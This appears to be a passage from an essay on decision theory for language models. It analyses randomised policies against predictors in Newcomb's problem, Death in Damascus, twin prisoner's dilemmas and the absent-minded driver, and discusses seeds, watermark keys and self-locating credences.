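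With a threshold predictor, a model earns more the less often it one-boxes, as long as its probability of one-boxing stays above one half. A model that one-boxes with probability 0.51 always gets the million and also takes the extra thousand 49% of the time, for an average of $1,000,490. At 0.501 it averages $1,000,499. At exactly one half the box is empty and the average falls to $500. No policy is best, because for any policy that earns the million, another that one-boxes slightly less often earns more. Bell and colleagues note that this can happen whenever payoffs jump as the probabilities change.

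The majority predictor has no such jump, but always one-boxing still isn't the best policy against it. Suppose the model two-boxes with a small probability q. It gains $1,000 × q on average, and the predictor leaves the box empty only if at least two of its three runs two-box, which happens with probability of about 3q². At q = 1/6,000, the expected gain is about 17 cents and the expected loss about 8 cents, so the model averages about 8 cents more than if it always one-boxed.

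An eight-cent gap hardly matters, but it grows with the number of runs. A predictor that takes the majority of 1,001 runs will almost never misjudge a model that one-boxes 57% of the time. One-boxing at that rate is close to the best policy against this predictor and earns about $425 more than always one-boxing. As such a predictor measures p more accurately, it behaves more like the threshold predictor, and a model can gain more by two-boxing as often as it can while still being predicted to one-box.

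A model that almost always two-boxes has little reason to start one-boxing against the majority predictor. If p is below about 1 in 3,000, this predictor fills the box so rarely that the model would earn slightly more on average by never one-boxing. Against the re-runner, any increase in p raises the model's expected earnings.

### With the seed and without it

The seed-holder and the re-runner pay the same on average for every value of p, but they distribute the money differently. In a hundred runs of the 73% model, the seed-holder pays $1,000,000 in each of the 73 one-boxing runs and $1,000 in each of the 27 two-boxing runs. The re-runner also fills the box in about 73 runs, but these include both one-boxing and two-boxing runs. The model takes one box and gets $1,000,000 in about 53 runs, takes one box and gets nothing in 20, takes both and gets $1,001,000 in 20, and takes both and gets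 $1,000 in 7.

Suppose the agent knows that p is 0.73 and that it isn't itself the predictor's test run. With the seed-holder, the answer it draws reveals what is in the box, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. With the re-runner, its answer gives it no further evidence about the box, so taking one box is worth $730,000 and taking both is worth $731,000, whichever answer it draws. An evidential decision theorist should therefore take one box against the seed-holder and both boxes against the re-runner, even though the best policy against either is to always take one box.

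Raising p from 0.73 to 0.75 adds an expected $1,998,000 per hundred runs with either predictor, but the gain is distributed differently. With the seed-holder, two runs switch from $1,000 to $1,000,000 and the other 98 are unaffected. With the re-runner, every run's chance of a full box rises by two percentage points, which is worth $20,000 per run, while the two runs that switch to one box each lose $1,000. A run's own choice doesn't affect whether the re-runner fills its box, so the benefit comes from the greater disposition to one-box and goes to every run, including those that two-box.

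The predictor's overall accuracy doesn't distinguish these two worlds. If the model one-boxes with probability 0.999, its answer is still no evidence about the box, even though the re-runner's forecast matches that answer 99.8% of the time, which seems to fit the highly reliable being of the original story. Lewis's threshold for a clash between EDT and CDT, 50.05% with these sums, applies to the average of the predictor's accuracy on one-boxing runs and its accuracy on two-boxing runs. For this model the re-runner is right about 99.9% of one-boxing runs and 0.1% of two-boxing runs, so the average is exactly 50%, as it would be for any other probability of one-boxing.

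Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, also hold that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant. They argue that the usual statement of the problem could describe two different games. The player's strategy is a probability distribution in both, but the games differ in which probabilities the player and the predictor each control.

Wolpert and Benford distinguish two games in Newcomb's problem. In the first, a player called Fearful sets the probability of one-boxing, and the predictor sets how its prediction depends on the choice. If the prediction always matches the choice, Fearful should one-box with certainty. In the second, a player called Realist sets a probability of one-boxing that stays the same whatever was predicted, and the predictor sets only how often it predicts each choice. Realist should always two-box. Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can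 play both games at once. If the prediction matches the choice at some fixed rate above one half, the choice can be independent of the prediction only if the player never randomises. They say the paradox disappears once one specifies which game is being played.

The seed-holder's game is Fearful's game with a perfectly accurate predictor. The re-runner's game matches neither Fearful's nor Realist's. The draw is independent of the prediction, as Realist assumes, but the model, rather than the predictor, sets how often the predictor predicts one box. So two-boxing can gain $1,000 on every draw even though always one-boxing is the best policy. Wolpert and Benford are right that one has to specify the game, but there are more than two possible games.

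### Who could foresee the draw?

Bell and colleagues think that an AI will typically face a predictor who knows its distribution but not its draws, because an AI can at least act pseudo-randomly, while someone who has its source code, for example, can predict the distribution it draws from. They point out that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor instead forecasts the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem can represent those versions, since the reward then depends only on the act.

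They also expect payoffs to vary smoothly with the policy in many realistic cases, such as when a predictor estimates p by running the model. They prove that in such cases there is at least one best policy and at least one ratifiable policy. Payoffs vary smoothly with the seed-holder, the re-runner and the majority predictor, but not with the threshold predictor or the strict Nozick predictor.

Their argument is persuasive when the predictor is an outsider, but less so when the predictor runs the model's server. A rival company's agent might have studied thousands of the model's answers, or even run its own copy if the weights are public, but it has no access to the random number generator on someone else's server.

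Some watermarking methods make the operator a potential seed-holder by design. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise text its model wrote. In the Gumbel watermark, which Aaronson proposed in 2022, a secret key replaces the usual source of randomness. According to *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026), the model's designer knows the key, and the program computes a seed for each token from the key and the few tokens before it.

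*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a watermarking system from Meta, describes the draw as the same Gumbel contest of noisy scores, except that each token's noise is computed from the key, the recent tokens and the token itself. "One" still wins 73% of the time, averaged over all possible keys.

Sander and colleagues point out, however, that with a fixed key the same prompt always produces the same text. If the 73% model faced Newcomb's problem a hundred times in the same words, it would one-box every time or two-box every time, depending on the key. Anyone with the key, the weights and the settings could predict the choice by running the model first, as long as rounding differences between the two runs don't change a token. Someone with only the key can detect the watermark afterwards but can't predict the text, because the draw also depends on the model's probabilities.

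The same draw looks random to someone without the key. *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (2026) states that the numbers are deterministic once the key is fixed, but that over the possible keys no feasible computation can tell them from truly random ones. So the operator can predict the 73% model perfectly, even though it looks like a randomiser to its users.

Users dislike getting the same text each time they regenerate an answer, so TextSeal chooses at random between two keys. If each key is equally likely and the answer is a single token, both keys give the same answer for about 61% of prompts like this one, and someone who holds both keys can predict it. For the other 39%, they know only that each answer has a 50% chance. Sander and colleagues note that SynthID, the watermark Google uses in Gemini, avoids the repetition in another way.

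A model or user without the key can reasonably treat the draw as a 73% chance, even though the key already settles it and the operator may know the result. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) prove that agents with limited computing power who meet their standard of rationality learn to value pseudo-random lotteries at their expected reward, just as they value truly random ones. For example, suppose one option pays $1 if some extremely remote binary digit of π is 1, and another pays 60 cents for certain. The digit is a mathematical fact, but no realistic agent can compute it, so the sensible choice is the 60 cents.

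*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies how much it matters whether a player can foresee the draw. In its example, Bob sends a robot to play a game for him, and Alice can pay to simulate the robot first. Under *pure-strategy simulation* she learns which action the robot will take, like the seed-holder. Under *mixed-strategy simulation* she learns only its probabilities, like the threshold predictor. If the robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, pure-strategy simulation lets Alice win every round and mixed-strategy simulation is useless. But if Bob picks at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, both kinds of simulation reveal the move, because Bob randomised before Alice ran the simulation.

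The main example is a trust game in which Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, she and Bob each gain $20,000, and if it defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. Without simulation, Bob always does better with a robot that defects, so Alice walks away. If she can pay $2,000 for pure-strategy simulation, there is an equilibrium in which she sometimes simulates the robot and sometimes lends without simulating, and the robot sometimes cooperates. Both Alice and Bob then expect to do better than if she had walked away.

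The improvement disappears with mixed-strategy simulation. Bob notices that Alice would still trust a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, or even a little less. Trusting the robot is worthwhile for her as long as it cooperates more than 100/120 of the time, or about 83.3%. Kovařík and colleagues have Bob settle on 83.5%. At that rate Alice expects to make only $200 by trusting the robot, which doesn't cover the $2,000 cost of inspecting it, so she walks away again.

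This is the same manoeuvre that earns nearly $1,000,500 from the threshold predictor. Alice's threshold arises because she does what is best for her given the probabilities she has learned, whereas the threshold of one half in Newcomb's problem might seem arbitrary. Knowing exactly how likely an agent is to cooperate can therefore be worth less than foreseeing what it will do, because the agent can cooperate just often enough to be trusted. Kovařík and colleagues show that mixed-strategy simulation can still help both players if Alice has an intermediate option, such as trusting Bob with less. Bob's robot then has to cooperate about 88% of the time to keep her full trust, which leaves her enough profit to make simulation worthwhile when its cost is low.

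### Death in Damascus

Randomising can at best earn an agent a little extra from a crude predictor in Newcomb's problem, but it is the only way to survive in Death in Damascus, where Death chose which city to wait in by predicting where the man would be.

Bell and colleagues give a symmetric version, in which survival is worth 10 in either city and death is worth 0. Death predicts where the man will go by sampling from the man's policy. If the man goes to Aleppo with probability p, he and Death end up in different cities with probability 2p(1 − p), so the policy is worth 20p(1 − p). Always going to the same city is worth 0. The only best policy is to choose each city with probability 0.5, which is worth 5. Going to Aleppo with probability 0.73 would average about 3.9.

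Randomising between two options ordinarily can't beat the better of the two, because an average can't exceed the larger of the numbers averaged. *Why Be Random?* asks whether randomised behaviour is therefore a mere heuristic or has a deeper justification that the familiar Bayesian analysis misses. Here it has one, because the value of going to Aleppo depends on how likely the man was to go there, so the values of both options change with the mixture.

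If Death knows the random seed, randomising does not help. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) describe a version in which life is worth $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. A causal decision theorist's deliberation, which stopped at two-thirds in the lopsided version, here settles on a 50.05% probability of staying. Soares and Levinstein assume that she then flips a mental coin with those odds. She can find no pattern in the coin, but Death knows how it will land, so she dies in whichever city she picks.

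Whether the predictor knows the agent's random seed makes no difference to the average payoff in Newcomb's problem, because the contents of the opaque box and the extra thousand are added together, whichever runs they fall on. In Death in Damascus, the payoff depends on whether the man's draw matches Death's forecast, so his average payoff falls by 5 if Death knows his seed. Oesterheld and colleagues describe another problem with this structure, in which one option pays 1/2 for certain and the other pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this problem, takes the first option, and nothing otherwise. A deterministic agent gets at most 1/2. An agent that takes the risky option a quarter of the time averages 0.5625 if the environment runs the program with its own seed, but the risky option never pays if the environment uses the agent's seed.

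Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) uses a coin toss to argue against CDT. In Lu's account of the case, *On Dicing with Death*, a merchant in Damascus offers, for a small fee, to toss a fair coin to decide whether you stay there or go to Aleppo. Death can predict whether you will accept but not how the coin will land. EDT recommends the coin because it gives you an even chance of survival, while choosing either city yourself means almost certain death. CDT never recommends the coin. Let x be your credence that Death is in Aleppo, and let survival be worth 10 and death 0. Staying in Damascus is then worth 10x, going to Aleppo 10(1 − x), and the coin 5 minus the fee. Whatever x is, one of the two cities is worth at least 5, so the coin is never the best option.

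*Dicing with death*, a blog post that discusses Ahmed's paper, offers a defence of CDT in which a causal decision theorist who follows the argument through ends up undecided between the cities, and something other than deliberation has to break the tie. The post quotes William Harper's remark that such an agent "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". Which theory does better then depends on whether Death can foresee how the tie breaks as well as how the coin lands.

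| Death can foresee | CDT scores | EDT scores |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In Ahmed's case, Death foresees only the tie-break. *Dicing with death* gives an argument that CDT doesn't really recommend indecision there. If you are undecided, you are certain to meet Death, so going to either city or tossing the coin looks better. But if you expect to go to Aleppo, Damascus looks better, and if you expect to toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks better because it saves the fee. No option is stable, and the post suggests that decision theory may have no answer here, or may need a further rule for choosing among unstable options.

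Lu objects that if Death can predict as well as the story requires, we need to explain why Death can't predict a coin, and argues that once we have an explanation, it is no longer clear that we should want the coin. For a language model, the explanation is easy to supply. The model's own sampler corresponds to the tie-break, and a hardware random-number generator that the model can call as a tool corresponds to the merchant's coin. An operator who holds the seed can predict the sampler's output but not the generator's. A model in Ahmed's predicament would do well to call the tool, even if its own probabilities were evenly split.

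### Is it fair to punish randomising?

Lu's worry does apply to some descriptions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor that doesn't know the seed can't be right about a single draw from the 73% model more than 73% of the time. A description therefore contradicts itself if it says that the agent randomises at those odds, that the predictor can't foresee the draw, and that the predictor is 99% accurate. Nozick's clause avoids the contradiction by having the predictor leave the opaque box empty if it predicts that the agent will randomise.

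In online discussions of Newcomb problems, some people object that it is cheating for the predictor to penalise an agent for randomising. The author of a problem can write in a punishment for any way of deciding. The predictor could leave the box empty for everyone who follows EDT, or for everyone who feels wistful while choosing, and we would learn nothing about how to choose. On this view, a fair predictor may forecast the agent's output or run the agent as many times as it likes, but it may respond only to what the agent does.

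An agent's distribution is part of its behaviour. Unlike feeling wistful, one-boxing 73% of the time instead of always changes what the agent does in the long run. If agents are allowed to randomise, they choose a distribution, so a payoff that depends on the distribution is no stranger than one that depends on the act. Some real situations also work this way. In the trust game, Alice isn't being unfair when she refuses to lend to a robot that defects 30% of the time.

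I find the reply convincing for penalties that grow with the amount of randomising, but less convincing for the strict version of Nozick's clause, under which a model that two-boxes once in a thousand runs wins an average of $1. A predictor that can only run the model can't enforce the strict version, because it would usually see only one-boxing.

A predictor can approximate the strict clause by running the model ten times and filling the box only if it one-boxes every time. A model that one-boxes 73% of the time then averages about $43,000, and one that two-boxes once in a thousand runs averages about $990,000. As the number of runs grows, the first figure falls towards the $270 the model would get under the strict clause, but there is never a sudden drop, and always one-boxing remains the best policy.

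The word "consciously" in Nozick's note is harder to defend. Suppose one agent deliberately rolls dice that give it a 73% chance of taking one box, and a language model has the same chance because its operator happened to set the temperature to 1. Neither a re-runner nor a threshold predictor could tell them apart. A being that filled the box for only one of them would be penalising the other for how it came to randomise, which is the kind of penalty the objectors have in mind.

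## Can reasoning inside one sample reach the best distribution?

When a predictor runs the model in advance to forecast its choice, every run gains if the model one-boxes more often. But each run gives only one answer, and its reasoning affects only that answer. Whether good reasoning leads a run to follow the best policy depends on what the run believes about the other runs and whether it knows which run it is.

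### Two copies with one probability

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, each player can give up 1 point so that the other gets 2. If two runs with different seeds each cooperate with probability p, each scores p points on average, so the best policy is to always cooperate.

If the two runs share a seed, the average payoff is still p, because they both cooperate with probability p and otherwise both defect and get 0. Whoever sets the policy therefore doesn't need to know whether the draws are independent, but a run deciding for itself does. Suppose the run follows EDT, and let q be the chance that its twin cooperates, given the act the run is considering. Cooperating is worth 2q − 1 and defecting is worth 2q. With a shared seed, q is 1 if the run cooperates and 0 if it defects, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 0. With separate seeds and a known p, q equals p either way, so defecting is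 better by 1. For the 73% cooperator, defecting is worth 1.46 and cooperating 0.46. If both copies reason this way and defect, each gets 0.

A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applied the same distinction to training. The reader wrote that if twins had their randomness fixed so that they always acted alike, training would not teach them to behave as CDT recommends.

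### What a run can learn from its own answer

Most agents don't know their own p. A footnote in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, an August 2026 research note on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of guessing how often you play paper in rock-paper-scissors. Each time you play it, your estimate should go up a little. Similarly, a run that doesn't know p learns something about its twin from its own choice, because both have the same p.

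Let m be the run's average estimate of p and V the variance of that estimate, which measures how unsure it is. Before either run answers, the chance that both cooperate is the average of p², which equals V + m². The chance that this run defects and the twin cooperates is the average of p(1 − p), which equals m − m² − V. Dividing by the chance of the run's own act gives

chance the twin cooperates, if I cooperate = (V + m²) ÷ m = m + V/m

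chance the twin cooperates, if I defect = (m − m² − V) ÷ (1 − m) = m − V/(1 − m)

The difference between the two is V/m + V/(1 − m), which simplifies to

shift = V ÷ (m(1 − m))

Cooperating means giving up 1. The twin's gift is worth 2, so cooperating raises its expected value by 2 × shift. EDT therefore recommends cooperating only if the shift is more than one half.

| Belief about p | Twin cooperates, if I cooperate | Twin cooperates, if I defect | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
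|---|---|---|---|---|
| p is 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.46 |
| Every value from 0 to 1 equally likely | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Values near 0 and 1 more likely: Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| p is 0 or 1, at even odds | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under EDT, an agent that considers every value of p equally likely should defect. If its belief about p is the U-shaped Beta(0.5, 0.5), cooperating and defecting are equally good. If it is sure that both copies are committed to the same choice but doesn't know which, it should cooperate.

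This agrees with Lewis's 75% threshold for these payoffs, because the average chance of a match is (1 + shift)/2, which reaches 75% when the shift is one half.

The rule is simple here because defecting gains 1 whatever the twin does. If a lone defector gets 10 instead of 2, the gain depends on what the twin does, so the required shift also depends on the estimate m. At m = 1/2, the shift must exceed 5/6.

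### Why self-knowledge makes the answer less informative

Beta(*a*, *b*) is a standard family of beliefs about an unknown probability. Loosely, it describes someone who has already seen *a* cooperations and *b* defections. The flat belief in the table is Beta(1, 1). For every member of the family, the shift is 1 ÷ (*a* + *b* + 1), so EDT cooperates only if *a* + *b* is less than 1. Each past answer the agent sees adds 1 to *a* or *b*. So an agent that starts with any belief in this family should defect once it has seen even one of its own past answers to the same prompt, even if that answer was to cooperate.

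When the benefit is larger relative to the cost, an evidential agent can see more of its own answers before it switches. The same footnoted calculation covers Newcomb's problem, because a predictor that fills the box with the model's own probability of one-boxing takes the place of the twin. One-boxing costs $1,000 and a full box is worth $1,000,000, so the shift needs to exceed only one in a thousand. An evidential agent that starts with the flat belief would one-box against the re-runner until it had seen 997 of its own answers. It would then be indifferent, and after one more answer it would take both boxes.

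Learning p leaves this agent with less money, even though p itself doesn't change and one-boxing is still the best policy. Similarly, if a developer measured how often a model cooperates with its copies and put the figure in the prompt, evidential reasoning would give a model that had been cooperating a reason to defect.

The agent's uncertainty about its own act, m(1 − m), is the sum of two parts: V, the uncertainty about which distribution the copies share, and the average of p(1 − p), the uncertainty about which sample this run will draw given that distribution. The twin shares the agent's distribution but draws its own sample. If cooperating takes 1 from the agent's payoff and adds 2 to the twin's, EDT recommends cooperating when V is the larger part. So even a theory that evaluates single acts does well here only to the extent that the act is evidence about the distribution.

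Philosophers call a related argument the tickle defence. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and an urge to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Under EDT, it seems people should not smoke, since smoking is evidence of the gene. EDT's defenders replied that a smoker who notices the urge, the "tickle", already has that evidence, so smoking adds nothing to it. In that case, self-knowledge keeps EDT from leading to bad advice. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, however, knowledge of p plays the role of the tickle, and it leaves both copies a point worse off.

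An agent that knows it follows EDT may not stay uncertain about p for long. If it concludes that it should cooperate, it can infer that p is close to 1. Any remaining chance of defecting then looks like noise from the sampler, which the twin doesn't share, so defecting looks better again. Cooperation is stable only if the agent's remaining doubt is about something both copies have in common, such as whether this wording tends to make the model defect.

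Actual reasoning traces can skip over this. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reproduces several traces from an experiment that trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on such games. In one game, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold their prices or slash them. According to the prompt, the other stallholder is an instance of the same model reading the same sheet. In a trace from the start of training, Kimi decides to hold because identical instances should give identical outputs. It considers that different seeds might make the instances independent, in which case slashing "might be safer", but drops the idea. In a trace from halfway through training, it acknowledges that the two outputs may not be identical, only drawn from the same distribution, but still treats the outcomes in which they differ as impossible.

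The inference would be sound for two greedy decoders with no rounding differences. It fails for sampled runs, which share a distribution but can draw different outputs from it. Kimi reaches the best act in these traces by assuming a certainty about its twin that it doesn't have. If it had corrected the mistake and stayed with EDT, it might have defected.

### The run that may be the predictor's

EDT reaches the best policy only if the run doesn't know its own probabilities. Another argument depends on a different kind of ignorance and works for a causal decision theorist.

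Suppose Newcomb's predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent. The simulated agent sees two boxes and weighs the same considerations, so an agent facing the boxes can't be sure that it's the real one. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty, which makes one-boxing better by $1,000,000. If it is real, the boxes are already filled and one-boxing loses $1,000. Cooper and colleagues, who credit versions of the idea to Scott Aaronson, Radford Neal and others, calculate the result at even odds:

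0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 in favour of one-boxing

One-boxing is better as long as the agent thinks there is more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is the simulation.

This situation is realistic for a language model, because a re-runner does run the model on the same prompt, and nothing in the context distinguishes the test run from the one that will receive the money. The earlier conclusion that an agent with a known p should take both boxes against a re-runner depended on the agent knowing that it wasn't the test run. Without that knowledge, CDT recommends one box. Knowing p doesn't undermine this argument, because the argument doesn't treat the run's answer as evidence about anything.

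The argument requires the simulated run to care about money that a different run will receive. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a similar assumption determines whether CDT cooperates. Suppose a run assigns equal probability to being player 1 or player 2, and cares about player 1's score in either case. If it is player 1, cooperating lowers that score by 1 point. If it is player 2, cooperating raises it by 2 points. On average, cooperating gains half a point, whatever p is, so CDT cooperates. But if the run cares about its own score, cooperating loses a point whichever player it is, so CDT defects. Cooper and colleagues avoid the question of whose score a run cares about by assigning a single payoff to the outcome of the whole problem and having every instance value that payoff.

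Functional decision theory recommends one-boxing because it treats the agent's decision as determining both the prediction and the real choice. In the simulation argument, each run determines only one of the two, and the causal theorist relies only on ordinary causation.

The argument is harder to apply when the predictor is imperfect. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a predictor with 75% accuracy tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. The agent always makes one real choice, and on tails there is also a simulated one. The agent therefore has to decide how likely it is that it's in the simulation.

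The puzzle has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, in which a woman is woken once or twice depending on a coin toss and asked how likely heads is. "Halfers" give the tails world probability 1/2 and split it between its two runs, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" weight each position by its expected number of runs, which gives 1/3. CDT one-boxes on both views, with an expected advantage over two-boxing of $249,250 for halfers and about $332,667 for thirders, but the choice of view matters in other problems.

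### The absent-minded driver

The counting rule comes from a puzzle that Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) used in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* to question how economists model forgetful agents. A man driving home at night has to leave the motorway at the second exit. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look identical, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

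When a program calls a language model twice with the same prompt and no record of the first call, the model is in the driver's position. It must sample from the same distribution both times, although each call draws a new sample.

If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, he leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p². His average is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

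Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* calculates that the best value is p = 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Always leaving gives 0 and always continuing gives 1, so randomising helps even though no predictor is involved.

Now suppose the driver has adopted this policy and finds himself at an exit. He always reaches the first exit, and he reaches the second two times in three. Counting as a thirder, he gives probability 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. If he leaves now, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second:

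3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

If he continues now from the first exit, he will reach the second and follow his policy there, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1:

3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Leaving and continuing score the same, so he has no reason to depart from his policy. The score is 8/5 rather than 4/3 because trips that reach both exits count twice, and those trips have higher payoffs. Neither deterministic policy passes this test. A driver who always continues is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. A driver who always leaves must be at the first exit, where continuing once would get him home.

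Piccione and Rubinstein thought that the plan and the choice at the exit could conflict. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the two stages differ but that there is no paradox. A conflict can arise if the driver assumes that changing his mind now would also change what he does at the other exit. If he keeps his odds of 3/5 and 2/5, continuing with probability 1/3 then seems to be worth 9/5, which is better than the 8/5 from keeping to the plan. But if he did that at both exits, his average would fall to 1. His reasoning agrees with the plan only if he treats the present choice as one draw and holds the policy behind the other draw fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) answered in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that they had meant to expose serious trouble in the usual model of such problems.

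The driver can confirm by calculation that he should continue with probability 2/3, but he can't carry that out by calculation alone. Leaving and continuing are both worth 8/5, so the calculation gives him no reason to prefer one, or to leave one time in three. He needs a die to randomize his choice. A language model has a sampler, but at temperature 1 it produces two-to-one odds only if the logits differ by about 0.69. A reasoning trace can end by recommending that the model continue with probability 2/3, but the logits for the next token aren't guaranteed to match that recommendation.

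### How far the method extends

In the driver's case, every instance is an exact copy that shares his policy. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that in all such cases the best policy is ratifiable under CDT with thirding. Cooper and colleagues ask whether this also holds when the other party depends on the agent more loosely than a copy does, as a predictor or a similar person might. They describe this relationship with a *dependence function*, which takes the agent's probabilities and returns the other party's.

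For the re-runner, the dependence function is p itself. For the predictor that takes the majority of three test runs, it is 3p² − 2p³, and the simulation argument still applies. There are now three test runs and one real run, so a run has a 3/4 chance of being a test. A test run decides the majority only if the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The gain from one-boxing balances the real run's loss of $1,000 when

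3 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 = $1,000

That equation holds at p ≈ 0.9998 and p ≈ 0.0002. The first is the best policy against this predictor. A causal agent that expects to one-box 99.98% of the time has no reason to change that probability.

| Dependence function | What Cooper and colleagues prove |
|---|---|
| A polynomial in the action probabilities with no negative coefficients | A fixed number of test runs reproduces it exactly, and CDT with thirding endorses every best policy |
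| Any continuous function | Models with more and more test runs approximate it, and some of the policies CDT endorses in those models approach the best policies of the real problem |
| Any differentiable function | CDT with a more general counting rule endorses every best policy directly |

The majority predictor belongs in the first row because 3p² − 2p³ equals 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which has no negative coefficients in p and 1 − p. The general rule, which Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Generalised Thirding, needs no simulations. Under this rule, the agent can give some credence to being the other party and suppose that its act would affect what that party does. Together, the credence and the effect must match how quickly the other party's probabilities change when the agent's change slightly.

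The proofs use the fact that, with these credences, an act's causal advantage is proportional to how much the policy's overall value would change if the policy shifted slightly towards that act. No small shift improves the best policy, so no act looks better than continuing to follow it.

The same fact explains why the method can endorse bad policies. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora. A drug wakes Theodora twice without letting her remember, and her cooperation counts only if she cooperates both times. Her choice at each awakening can be modelled as running three simulations of Dorothea, then copying the majority with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite with probability 1/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated. CDT endorses three policies. The best,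 cooperating with probability about 0.88, is worth about 2.19. Never cooperating is worth 2.08, and cooperating with probability about 0.36 is worth 1.68, the worst of all possible policies. The value is flat at 0.36, so a small shift in the probability brings no first-order gain there either.

The majority predictor has the same problem. A causal agent can also endorse always two-boxing, because if the other two test runs are certain to two-box, a third can't change the majority. An agent that expects to two-box will see no reason to stop, although its policy earns $1,000 and another earns a million. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, and they leave open how an agent would find such a policy.

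The general rule is needed when no number of test runs is enough. In a second version, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time, and the probability that Theodora cooperates at both awakenings exactly equals the medicated Dorothea's overall probability of cooperating. Theodora's probability of cooperating at each awakening is then √(0.8p + 0.1), where p is Dorothea's probability of cooperating when she isn't choosing at random. This isn't a polynomial in p. Dorothea's best policy is always to cooperate. Under the general rule, she assigns probability 1/6 to being herself, where cooperating loses 2, and 5/6 to being Theodora, where it gains 3 with probability 0.2. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore 1/6.

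### Where the argument fails

A jump in the dependence function can defeat every version of the method. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if the agent has any chance of drinking it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100 and abstaining 0, so the best policy is never to drink. An agent that expects to follow this policy knows that the wine is safe. Drinking would gain it 1 if it is the real agent and make no difference if it is the predictor, because the real agent won't drink. So drinking looks better, and the agent can't settle on abstaining. Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of which instance one is can fix this if the theory gives some weight to being any exact copy that exists and none to situations that can't arise.

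The method can cope with some jumps. Against the predictor that leaves Newcomb's opaque box empty for any randomiser, an agent that thinks it might be the predictor still has something at stake, because the prediction matters even if the real agent takes one box. The wine is harder because the prediction stops mattering as soon as the agent behaves well. (A threshold predictor raises no question of endorsement, since there is no best policy against it.)

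A run must also think of itself as one draw rather than as the whole distribution, even when it supposes it is being simulated. Cooper and colleagues test this with a predictor that runs four simulations and puts $3 in a box only if all four act alike. An agent can pay $1 for box 1 or box 2, or take neither. If all four simulations take the same box, the money goes in the other one, and if all four decline, it goes in a box at random. The best policy buys a box only about 4.6% of the time, choosing between the two with odds of about 79 to 21, for an average profit of about a cent. An agent that imagines being one of the four simulations can endorse this policy, but one that imagines its whole policy passing through the predictor can't, because it always prefers the box it was less likely to take and so can't endorse any policy that favours one box.

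Small differences in the prompt raise another difficulty. Cooper and colleagues mention a twin prisoner's dilemma in which the twins wear differently coloured shoes. Each can see which twin she is, so she can't be unsure about it in the ordinary way, even though the twins still reason alike. Two copies of a language model are often in this situation, because one is told "you are player A" and the other "you are player B". To recover the best policy, a run that has just read that it is player A would have to give some credence to being player B. Cooper and colleagues allow such credences because they want an agent's self-locating credences to follow the dependence between decisions, whatever the agent observes. A causal theorist who thinks beliefs should fit the evidence may see this as a serious objection to justifying one-boxing this way.

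The method also assumes that the instances draw independently. Cooper and colleagues show why this matters using a simpler version of the problem where each box costs a dollar. The predictor simulates the agent once and puts $3 in the box the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if it took neither. If the simulation and the real agent draw independently, the best policy is to choose a box by flipping a fair coin. The real agent then finds the money half the time and makes 50 cents on average. CDT endorses only this policy.

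If the real agent and its simulation share a draw, as they do when the predictor holds the model's seed, the agent always picks the box its simulation picked, and that box is always empty. The best policy is therefore to keep the dollar. A causal agent can't endorse that policy. Whatever it thinks the simulation did, the box the simulation was less likely to take has at least a one-half chance of containing the money, so buying that box seems to have an expected gain of at least 50 cents if the agent is real. If the agent is the simulation, it has no reason to decline either. So it buys a box and loses a dollar every time.

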